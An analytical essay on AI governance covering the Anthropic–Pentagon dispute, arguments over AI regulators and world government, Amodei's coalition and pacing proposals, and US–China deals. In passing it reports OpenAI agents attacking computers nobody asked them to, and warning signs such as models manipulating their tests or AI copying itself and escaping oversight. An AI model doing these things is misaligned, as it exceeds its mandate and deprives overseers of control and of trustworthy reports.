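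On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

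Both decisions stand for now, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with much of the rest of the government and with contractors' other customers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The administration was not united, and Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban that month after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

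Even without a licensing law, the American government could already hold up a frontier model by means other than procurement. In mid-2026, an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to new models. Such a directive is not necessarily an abuse, because export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals.

### From "relevant" to "catastrophic risk"

Patel thinks that people who worry about AI safety, including those at Anthropic, have been naive about regulation. He accepts that race dynamics are a real problem. But he expects any regulator these people create to apply terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", which he thinks a government could interpret to mean almost anything. It might say that a model is manipulating the public if it criticises the president's tariffs, threatens national security if it refuses to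 help with mass surveillance, or poses an autonomy risk if it has its own sense of right and wrong.

His precedent is the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government argued that all the phone records were relevant because some of them might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme for years, until Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected the government's reading of the law in 2015, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection the same year.

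A record is normally "relevant" only if it is connected to a particular investigation. Once officials could say that a connection might turn up later, every record qualified. "Catastrophic risk" could be stretched in the same way, because no honest tester can say that a frontier model has no chance of contributing to a disaster. If any chance is enough to fail the test, every model fails, and an official can choose which company to penalize. Something like this had already happened to Anthropic. Michael's worry about opaque models applied to all of the department's AI suppliers, but only Anthropic received the label.

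The comparison is weaker when a regulator blocks a company's model, because the company knows about it and can sue. Anthropic went to court within two weeks of Hegseth's announcement. The NSA's interpretation of the law survived so long partly because the people whose records it collected did not know about it and could not sue. The precedent fits better when the company and the government both have reasons to keep quiet, for example if a regulator privately asks for users' chat logs and the company agrees.

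The D.C. Circuit's ruling, six months after Patel's essay, gives him a closer example. Congress wrote the 2018 law to protect government supply chains, and Patel describes its original target as parts from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Two judges have now applied it to an American company that openly refused a contract term. But the two cases together support him less, because the D.C. Circuit also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The judges who let the department stretch the 2018 law did not dispute that it had overreached under Section 3252. This is some evidence that narrow terms can limit the government, even though vague ones can be stretched.

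Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists Patel among the signatories of a brief supporting Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer of the case. But his conclusion conflicts with Anthropic's own argument that the most advanced AI may eventually need regulation like that of nuclear energy or finance.

### Would a new regulator make things worse?

Patel concludes that a government willing to use old laws against an AI company would do more damage with a law designed for AI. One reply is that there are good and bad ways for a government to get involved. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and has long called for more oversight of AI, made this point in answer to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had accused people like him of hypocrisy for wanting government control of AI and then opposing it. Wiblin argued that someone who supports a fire chief's power to close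 streets can still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

Wiblin also suggests how to tell regulation from punishment. A government that really feared private companies were building something as dangerous as nuclear weapons would regulate the whole industry, ask Congress for new laws and worry about leaks to China, but this one singled out a company that had rejected its terms. He adds that the department later accepted the same contract termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

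This is a good answer to Andreessen, but Wiblin was not replying to Patel, who could agree with all of it. Patel worries that the people who design a careful regulator will not be the ones who run it. Cities tolerate the risk of a corrupt fire chief because fires are worse and because residents can see when a street is closed for no reason. A corrupt AI regulator would be harder to spot, because model tests leave so much to judgement and a lot of the evidence would have to stay secret.

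Another reply is that opposing an AI regulator would not remove the powers that a government can already abuse. The abuse happened without any such regulator, and if Congress never creates one, a president will still have the Defense Production Act, export controls and the power to choose contractors. Patel himself also lists permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and quiet pressure on the larger technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money.

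That is true, but a new power could still add to the government's leverage. The pressure available under the old laws did not make Anthropic give in, even though it stood to lose billions of dollars. It could refuse partly because most of its customers were outside the government and could keep buying its models. A regulator whose approval was required for every new model could threaten its sales to all of them. Delay alone might be enough to make a company give in. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on an expedited case, and a model that waits six months for approval may be out of date before a judge hears the case.

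Patel's argument is strong against a power to approve or block models, but much weaker against some other rules. A law that makes companies publish their safety tests or report accidents gives officials less to threaten them with. A new law could also give companies protections that the old laws lack, such as a hearing before a ban takes effect. Patel doesn't separate these cases when he argues from the abuse of old laws to the danger of any regulator designed for AI. He does admit that some regulation may be inevitable, and says he does not know how to design it safely.

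Patel proposes banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws that limit what the government may do with AI. These laws would have to define terms too. As Patel says, no government will call its own programme "mass surveillance", so officials could read a ban on it narrowly, just as they might read "catastrophic risk" broadly. A ban on harmful uses also does little about loss of control or people abroad who ignore it.

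Patel's opposition to a government takeover of AI also rests partly on his forecast that several companies will keep building comparable models. He says that if a single company were about to pull so far ahead that it could take over the world, it would not be acceptable for that company to be private. He also expects that other companies will be able to match today's best models within a year, so a government whose first supplier refuses to help with surveillance will soon find another. On that view, resisting a regulator protects the companies from pressure but does not protect citizens from the government. Patel thinks only laws and political norms can protect citizens.

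### From domestic law to treaties

Patel was writing about American law, so his objection applies to international rules only where they give powers to national regulators. It hardly applies to the incident channel between the United States and China, which gives neither government new authority over its companies, but it applies fully to the power to pause development in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose.

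A treaty could also make a bad domestic law harder to remove. Congress could repeal an ordinary licensing law that it regretted. But if a treaty required the law, repeal would break a promise to other countries, and officials who wanted to keep their powers could use that to argue against it. Those countries would also be unlikely to help a company that the regulator was persecuting. Their inspectors would be checking whether the regulator let dangerous models through, and a regulator that blocked a safe model for political reasons would still be meeting its obligations to them.

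## The case that a global authority would be more dangerous than none

A company or scientist that a national regulator persecutes can go abroad. Some people oppose a strong international authority for AI because it could take away that option. If one body held power everywhere, its abuses would reach everywhere, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to intervene. The argument is much older than AI, and most versions are about a world government, which would have far more power than the agencies in most proposed AI treaties.

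### Kant and Caplan on world government

In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant argued that independent states with no federation between them are in a state of war even when nobody is fighting. He still preferred this to a single power that absorbed all the others. He thought that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league whose members would keep the peace with one another but accept no common ruler.

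Kant did not reject every kind of world state. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that reason points towards a growing union that would eventually include all nations, and he settles for the league because states refuse to go that far. The passage on despotism is about rulers who want to secure peace by ruling the world themselves. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of the essay, also links the danger of despotism to a union imposed by coercion. On this reading, Kant gives little reason to fear a treaty that states join freely.

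The economist Bryan Caplan gave a modern version of this warning in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Kant expected a universal despotism to fall apart, but Caplan fears that it would last. Totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people live and think, killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan thinks this was largely luck. Military defeat ended Nazi rule. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened when their most brutal leaders died and less committed ones took over. Economic failure did not bring them down, since Stalin and Mao were very secure in power while millions of people starved.

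According to Caplan, the new leaders moderated their policies mainly because they could see that other countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant by cutting off contact with other countries, but it would then learn less from them and might fall far enough behind for them to overthrow it. A world government would have no foreign example to hide and no rival to keep up with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

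Caplan admits that there are few cases to learn from, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one. North Korea fits the theory poorly, because it has survived two changes of leader next to a much richer South Korea. A free neighbour can therefore take a very long time to undermine such a regime.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the 5% figure would imply about a one-in-five chance of a world state (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 5%). Caplan says his estimates are guesses, but they imply that nearly all of the risk comes from countries merging, which he expects to take centuries. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated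 the 5% estimate and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, uses the term "singleton", which is broader than "world government". *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful AI.

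A singleton could end arms races, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. When a state goes bad today, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and the rest can see that other countries do better. None of these protections would exist under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thinks that new surveillance and security technology might let it last forever. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies inside it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

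In 2019, Bostrom gave a reason to consider strong global institutions despite these dangers. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology may reach a point where civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world is governed very differently. Suppose someone discovered a way to destroy a city with materials that anyone can buy. If even one person in a million wanted to use it, the threat of punishment would not save civilisation. Police would have to stop nearly every attempt, and some global body would have to stop states from using such weapons or sheltering people who did. A country that refused to watch its citizens closely, even out of respect for their privacy, could expose everyone to disaster.

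Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. He acknowledges that this could help a despot, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the risk. But he argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because the system would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. He also suggests that a system built in calm times that needed permission from several independent groups to operate might be safer than one that frightened governments rushed to build in a crisis.

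This argument supports extreme surveillance only if individuals or small groups can cause a catastrophe cheaply. Training a frontier model still takes enormous data centres, which a government can find without watching everyone. The argument would be stronger if training became cheap, or if someone stole a dangerous model that could run on ordinary computers.

### The dispute over an AI pause

In 2023, as campaigners called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed the idea in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She thought governments would probably never agree on a global halt, because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating. If they did agree, she thought the institutions needed to enforce the halt would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

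In the discussion that followed, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a global halt worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals at only 1–2%. With these numbers, a halt would do much more harm than good even if it removed the whole risk from AI, because it would add at least 15 times as much risk of tyranny. But someone who thought the risk from AI was 50% could accept her estimate of tyranny and still favour a halt.

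A supporter of a moratorium asked Belrose whether the halt she had in mind would involve a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections by several countries. Belrose answered that her estimate allowed for an ordinary treaty, but that a global governing body would very likely be necessary and would be the main source of the danger. Her 30–40% estimate therefore depends on the claim that an ordinary treaty could not hold. In the comments, she did support regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities.

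In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued in more detail that an ordinary treaty would fail. Governments have not eliminated tax havens, despite having good reasons to cooperate against them. A country that broke a long AI pause might gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

Training would also become cheaper. Barnett thought that 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million at the time, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. The price of computing had halved every two to three years, and by one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends held, the $1 million run would cost around $2,500 five years later. Inspectors could not enforce a ban by watching large data centres if anyone with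 a few thousand dollars could break it.

A halt would probably slow these trends, because companies would have less reason to invest in chips and new methods. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would slow them further by restricting research. Barnett sees these restrictions as the greatest threat to freedom, because stopping better methods from spreading means policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

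Barnett also warned that a short pause could turn into a long one. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could also become permanent if companies had to prove their models were safe, since nobody knows how to do that. A fixed end date would help only if governments kept to it. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and that the police state could be justified if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. He did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that it was.

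### Peter Thiel and the US government

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, presents the argument in religious terms. In lectures and interviews in 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist could take over the world by talking constantly about existential risks, including AI, and promising peace and safety. In his account, frightened people would accept a world government that halted technological progress and never gave up power. When Thiel made this case to him, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether such a ruler might find Palantir's tools useful.

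Without the theology, this is close to Caplan's view that exaggerated fears of doom could lead to a world government. That risk is a reason to examine claims of emergency carefully, but it can't show whether a particular danger is real. Caplan concedes that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only assess evidence. Trump's promise in November not to allow strong regulation of AI continued this policy.

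The administration accepts some international verification. In the same week as Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using an AI system to check compliance. The administration seems to object specifically to limits on AI.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, defend a similar position from outside the government. They worry mainly that authoritarian states would break an AI treaty while the United States gave up its competitive lead. They also argue that limits on AI could restrict speech and access to knowledge. The First Amendment protects Americans from such restrictions by their own government, but other countries might press the United States to surrender some of that protection.

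The argument about speech is a real reason to fear a global authority. The argument about cheating is a reason to fear one less, because a treaty that China and Russia could ignore at will would have very little power to tyrannise anyone. An AI treaty could harm the United States by being too weak to bind its rivals or threaten freedom by being too strong to resist, but it could hardly do both.

### A world state and a treaty with inspectors

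*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that some scholars of "global governance" envision a formal world state and others a much looser system. A world state would have its own police and could give orders directly to individuals. Under a typical arms-control treaty, inspectors report what they find, and member governments decide how to respond. The members also keep their own laws and armed forces, and can withdraw.

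The table compares what a world state, a treaty requiring safety tests, and the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would each do to the protections that Caplan and Bostrom describe.

| Protection | World state | Testing treaty | *If Anyone Builds It* draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can move abroad | No | Yes | Yes, but AI researchers would face similar controls in every member state |
| People can compare their country with others | No | Yes | Yes, except that no country could try out more advanced AI |
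| Rival states can overtake a bad government | No | Yes | Yes, but not by building more advanced AI |
| A country can leave | Only by seceding | Yes, after giving notice | After a year's notice and giving up its large chip clusters, with the threat of attack if it then tries to build superintelligence |

Caplan's fear hardly applies to the testing treaty. A treaty that leaves the number of countries unchanged falls under the 0.1% estimate, unless it makes a later merger more likely. Caplan gives an environmental example of how this could happen, in which governments replace separate treaties with a single broad one, pressure countries that stay out, and create an agency with so much influence over the economy that it gradually becomes a government. AI regulation could follow the same path if AI became part of most economic activity.

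If an AI treaty raised the chance of a world state by one percentage point, Caplan's numbers would imply about a quarter of a percentage point of extra risk, which is small but not negligible for a disaster that might last 1,000 years. His main example of gradual unification is the European Union, which he thought had gone perhaps halfway to a regional government. Britain left the EU in 2020, which shows that integration can go a long way without taking away a member's ability to leave.

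The *If Anyone Builds It* draft is a much harder case. Its agency would have no army or general power to tax, and it would leave most of national life alone. But it would come close to being a singleton on the training of advanced AI, because no country could opt out of the ban, even by refusing to sign.

Supporters of a global authority would say that if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that let countries leave and build it would offer little safety. A state can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a bomb. But each measure that makes leaving harder also removes some of the protection against a bad authority.

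The force a treaty needs depends partly on how many people could build the dangerous system and how long the treaty has to last. An agreement could give researchers time to work on safety without lasting for decades. The argument that a global authority could become tyrannical is therefore weak against inspections of the largest data centres, but much stronger against a permanent ban that has to keep working as computers improve.

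### The Hobbesian case

The 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common ruler live in constant danger and would do better to submit to a powerful state. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, describes how someone could apply the same reasoning to countries. Without a global authority, they might race to develop AI and neglect safety and justice, which could lead to disaster for many people and perhaps even totalitarianism. A global authority could force all countries to show restraint.

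Kant noticed a weakness in comparing states to people in Hobbes's state of nature. Those people have no laws to protect them, but the citizens of a state already do, so Kant thought that states had no right to force one another under a wider legal order. States can also make limited agreements without accepting a ruler. In 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. A global authority is one way out of a dangerous race, but anyone making the Hobbesian argument for it would have to show that lesser agreements can't work.

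Coeckelbergh does not think the case for global governance depends on Hobbes. Some countries already regulate AI, so the world may not be heading for complete anarchy. But good rules in Europe may do little for people elsewhere, so Coeckelbergh argues that justice and equality require a global framework. Councils and international agreements could provide it without a world government. The tyranny objection hardly affects this weaker argument, because nobody would have to hold supreme power. However, an appeal to justice won't stop a government determined to win an AI race, though it may persuade willing governments to share rules.

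Coeckelbergh also replies to the charge that global governance is undemocratic, arguing that it need not copy the nation state and could be more democratic than the United Nations is now. This doesn't answer Caplan, who expects any world government to begin democratically but fears it would later turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside to help or to serve as an example. Letting member states keep their own armies, courts and right to leave would protect against that better than a democratic founding would.

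### Dominance without a treaty

Power could become concentrated even without a treaty. Bostrom thinks a singleton could form if one agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. That agency might be a government, or a company that had grown too powerful for its government to control. Unlike the founders of a treaty body, it would not have had to negotiate limits on its power.

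Belrose fears sudden concentrations of power too, but thinks a pause could cause one. The AI chip performance that a given sum buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, if governments paused training but not chip development, the same sum would buy 16 times the performance after ten years. Whoever restarted first could then jump far ahead. This is a good reason for a treaty to cover chips and to lift any pause gradually.

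Caplan doubts that anyone could turn a breakthrough in AI into control of the world, arguing in a footnote replying to Bostrom that modern communications would let others copy it before its owner had time to reshape world politics. Patel expects rivals to match today's best models within a year, which gives this some support. However, copying a frontier model also requires huge numbers of chips, and the countries that control their supply can refuse to sell them. A lead of a few months could also matter much more than it does now if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

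A dominant country should be judged by the same test as a world authority, which is whether anyone outside it could still resist or offer people a different life. McBride and Thierer want the United States to stay ahead, and warn that Chinese control over the direction of AI would threaten the liberal world order. American dominance would at least come with elections and constitutional rights, but people in other countries can't vote in those elections and have much less protection under the Constitution. Their governments could still offer an alternative as long as the leading country did not use its AI to disarm or control them.

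A treaty that imposed similar limits on the United States and China could make it harder for either to gain that kind of control, and so help preserve the independent countries that Caplan sees as the main protection against lasting tyranny. A treaty designed to keep one side permanently ahead could have the opposite effect.

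## The case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI and use their lead to set the rules. In June 2026 he proposed a coalition whose members would share advanced chips and deny them to rivals. An authoritarian state could join later only if it accepted the coalition's conditions. By November he also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

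Amodei has a stake in the outcome as Anthropic's chief executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the leader. But the testing rules he proposes would bind Anthropic too, and his arguments can be right even if they serve his company's interests.

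### The June plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first proposes domestic regulation under which outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of those dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Coalition members would adopt compatible rules, which would also spare companies a different test in every country.

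Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, and jointly deny both to adversaries. They would pool AI-driven intelligence and help defend one another. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, an end to bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies, then admit less natural partners that met the standards, and ideally the whole world.

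Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement requires only an approved system of AI regulation, a condition China could meet without changing its political system. To meet Amodei's condition, the Communist Party would have to give up some of the tools it uses to stay in power.

A virus designed with AI would infect people inside and outside the coalition. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that rules for such dangers must be verified wherever the risks arise and seen as legitimate by those who must comply, and that a closed group can't easily achieve either. Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included rivals as well as friends. The Soviet Union helped draft that treaty, however, whereas China would be joining a system that its rivals had designed. The treaty also had unequal terms despite its wide participation, since it let five countries keep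 their nuclear weapons.

### Three steps to a slower frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was more alarmed. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed to slow the growth of AI capabilities, though not to stop it, in three steps that need not happen strictly in order:

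1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

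Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei (2026) restated the other two in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The second is now for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. The third names China and calls for coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He welcomed the new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents, but still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

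The June plan offered chips as a reward for joining. The third step is to seek China's cooperation on safety while withholding chips, so China would have to want the cooperation for its own sake.

### What China might do with a lead

The case for the coalition depends on the claims that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it to dominate others, that democracies can keep their lead, and that the coalition's members will remain democratic.

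Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) notes that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, a limit that AI may remove. The paper also reports that China's military has bought commercial models, some of which coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first able to use it to find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

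*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one reason for concern about China, that it is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". That describes how the Chinese Communist Party treats people in China, and a government can terrify its own citizens without planning to dominate those of other countries. China's hacking of foreign governments and companies is better evidence of a threat abroad, though the United States also hacks its rivals and puts AI into weapons.

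Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei never explains what a "lead" is. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Nor is a better model enough to produce a drone, since somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factory and train the unit that flies it. Bauschard would instead ask whether one side can do something the other cannot detect, counter or recover from.

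This is a good objection to panic over a few months' difference on a benchmark, but it is less convincing when the gap is several years, especially if AI also speeds up weapons research. In its paper, Anthropic does break the competition into parts. It calls model capability the most important one, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them more cheaply.

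Bauschard also sees a contradiction. Amodei fears that people may lose control of advanced AI, yet when he discusses China, he assumes that governments will be able to control the same systems. Both dangers could be real, since nobody knows which kind of system will emerge. But the more likely a loss of control is, the less it matters which government is ahead.

A large American lead could also cause the conflict it is meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should therefore reassure its rivals out of self-interest, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging. Amodei's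 coalition offers China a way in, but that does little to reassure the Chinese Communist Party, which sees the conditions for joining as a threat to its rule.

### How long the lead can last

Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI by 2028, mainly because of their advantage in chips. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by smuggling chips. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which export law doesn't cover, and practise distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and imitate its abilities. Anthropic's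 estimate is based on the assumption that governments stop much of this.

They had not done so by November. In Part 2, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That limits his plan, because he argued in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. He had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a year at most. If every American company matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model, they would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

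Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be far too short in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

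Chip controls also have limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier American rules. The controls raised China's costs, but its developers adapted by making models that needed less compute. Anthropic replies that finding ways to use less compute takes many experiments, which also need chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls also cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

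The United States has not kept a steady policy either. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review, then tightened access again in November. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. A coalition that plans around a two-year lead needs several governments to keep the same policy for years, even though companies want to sell to China.

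### When the race becomes an excuse

Politicians who share Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead often draw the opposite conclusion about safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both American parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In 2018, Xi Jinping had similarly told China to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies.

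Within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Amodei would answer that a close race pushes governments and companies to cut back on safety, so a wider lead would allow them to be more careful. But only the domestic half of his plan, with its compulsory tests and power to block models, would require them to be. A government that tightened chip controls first and left the tests for later would be following his advice on China while making the race he fears more likely.

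### A leading member that misuses AI

The third claim is the weakest, as Amodei partly concedes. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He warns that a drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and that software could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from data already on sale. When he proposed the coalition, the government he expects to lead it had already blacklisted his company for refusing to drop a limit on mass surveillance.

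He does not explain who would decide that a member had broken the rule against repression. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which seems to leave that decision to the accused country. NATO faced a similar problem. Its treaty mentions democracy and individual liberty, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

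Expelling the United States would be especially hard, because its companies design most of the chips that other members would join to get. Its allies have some leverage, because American companies rely on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But they also depend on American military protection, so they would probably tolerate a good deal of repression in the United States before cutting off its supplies.

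The coalition might make abuse easier in one respect. If members share AI-driven intelligence, a government that is legally prohibited from watching its own citizens could ask an ally to do it. To prevent this, the membership rules would have to forbid a government from receiving information that its own law bars it from collecting.

### Deals that do not need trust

Others think the United States should negotiate with China now, whatever it thinks of China's government. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who spent years in the international effort against money laundering, expects no early agreement on surveillance, censorship or the values AI should serve (*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, 2026). But neither government gains from an AI system that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone start an epidemic.

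Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must do when one appears. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. Suppose both governments agreed that a company must pause certain training once AI agents did nine-tenths of its research unsupervised. The pause would come before the dangerous ability emerged, and neither government would have to accept a permanent limit on how fast it develops AI.

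Neither side can easily tell whether the other has really stopped. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the American government what was happening inside Anthropic, but Beijing would have little reason to believe them. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating so risky and expensive that it is no longer worthwhile. In the two-state game described earlier, this would lower the payoff from racing alone, which can work even if neither side trusts the other.

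In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) rely more on pressure. They argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten "throttling" and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown that binds both countries. Chips are the obvious target. Amodei would use chip controls to preserve a lead, while Salib would use them as a bargaining chip. In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib had already argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that Chinese advances made collaboration the rational choice.

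The country that is behind does better under a ceiling on capability than under a speed limit like Amodei's, which favors the leader. Suppose Chinese companies trail American ones by eight months and both countries agree to progress at half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 16 months to reach today's American level. If both agree instead to stop at that level, China can catch up in eight months. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is close to a ceiling, and it would give China a founding seat on the council that governs it. A deal might start with a speed limit and add a ceiling as models approach an agreed level of danger.

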